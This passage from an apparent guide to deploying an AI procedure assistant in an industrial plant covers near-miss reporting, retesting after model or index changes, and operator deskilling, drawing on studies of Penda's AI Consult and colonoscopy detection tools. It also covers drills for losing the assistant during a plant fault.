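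Near-miss reports can reveal problems that a sample misses. Any member of Penda's staff can file a report, and for each of the 12 filed during the 2025 study, reviewers asked how serious the event was, whether the tool had contributed to it and whether the tool could have prevented it. They found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases from the group without the tool, showing the hidden red alerts might have prevented the mistake, and one of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. An infant in the other group died after the tool had raised several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A plant should therefore log whether each reply actually appeared on the operator's screen.

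Operators will report near misses only if they won't get into trouble for it. The report form should take less than a minute to fill in and attach the exchange with the assistant automatically. A report such as "The assistant showed revision 4 and I noticed" is valuable even though nothing went wrong.

### Retesting after a change

Penda designed AI Consult so that engineers can easily swap in another model, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that performance is tied to a specific version. They expect newer versions to do better. That is plausible on average, but a newer version can still introduce an error in a critical procedure.

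| Change | What to repeat before operators see new replies |
|---|---|
| One revised procedure | Questions about that procedure and similar ones, and a search for the old revision |
| A rebuilt index or new embedding model | Retrieval tests for every procedure |
| A new language model | The full set of tests, a period of logged replies and some simulator sessions |
| New instructions, limits or permissions | Questions the assistant must refuse, and questions it must answer |

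Even small changes to settings need testing. During the trial, a temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. A similar mistake at a plant could let the assistant answer questions it should refuse.

When the supplier offers a new model, the plant can run it alongside the old one. Operators still see the old model's replies, while the software logs the new model's replies. Reviewers need to read only the pairs that differ in a condition, a number or a refusal, plus a small sample of pairs that agree, because both models can be wrong in the same way. This works only if the contract forbids the supplier from changing the model without notice. The plant should also keep the old version ready so it can switch back within minutes.

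### Whether skills fade

A good assistant may make operators worse at working without it. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA in 2024 and 2025 worried that people's knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over their tasks. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced a non-conversational AI that detects possible growths during the examination.

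The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits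 would still matter to patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection tool. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

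The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial was also weakened by the fact that some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and that people learn over three and a half years whatever tool they use. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

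Clinicians may have learned from using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and did not fall among those without it. The clinicians with the tool were avoiding some problems before it flagged them. But because this measure relies on the software's own alerts, they may partly have learned to write notes that trigger fewer of them.

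None of these studies is about looking up procedures, so it is unclear how fast operators who always ask the assistant would lose that skill. The plant can find out only if it measures operators' unaided performance before introducing the assistant. If 30 operators answer five questions each and get about 80% right, the measured change between two such tests has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A drop as small as the Polish one could go unnoticed, so the plant should also record how long operators take and keep adding results over the years.

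Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that some loss of practice is acceptable when a tool reliably takes over a task and frees attention for other tasks. The loss becomes unsafe when the institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling routine work or simulation with the AI turned off. At the plant, it is acceptable for operators to become slower at searching old event reports, but not to forget that the discharge valve must be shut.

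### Drills for loss of the assistant

The assistant is most likely to fail when operators need it. A power or network fault that trips a pump may also cut off the assistant, and a cyberattack could disable it along with other systems. Drills should therefore combine the loss of the assistant with a plant fault, rather than simulate it during normal operation.

In one simulator drill, the instructor trips pump 2A and turns off the assistant just after the operator types a question. The crew has to find revision 5 of the procedure on paper, confirm the valve position and decide whether to start pump 2B. The instructor records how long the operator waits for a reply before giving up, how long it takes to find the procedure, and whether the crew checks every condition. The instructor counts a minute spent retyping the question as a failure, even if the pump starts safely. The screen should make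 the loss of the assistant obvious with a message such as "Assistant unavailable: use paper procedures".

A partial failure is harder to notice. The assistant may still find documents after it has lost its link to live readings, or the index may have stopped updating the day before revision 5 came out. In a second drill, the instructor cuts only the link to live readings and checks whether operators notice that the valve reading is missing or old.

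The crew should also practise bringing the assistant back into service after an outage. Before anyone uses it again, someone has to load the revisions issued during the outage, check that the readings are current and run a short set of test questions. Replies from before the outage should stay marked as out of date.

Every operator should take part in such a drill, including those who have never worked without the assistant. If a crew can't find and apply the start conditions in the time available, the plant should stop extending the assistant to new questions until the crew can. Regular shifts without the assistant, on low-risk days, give operators practice between drills and show whether the paper copies are still complete and easy to find.
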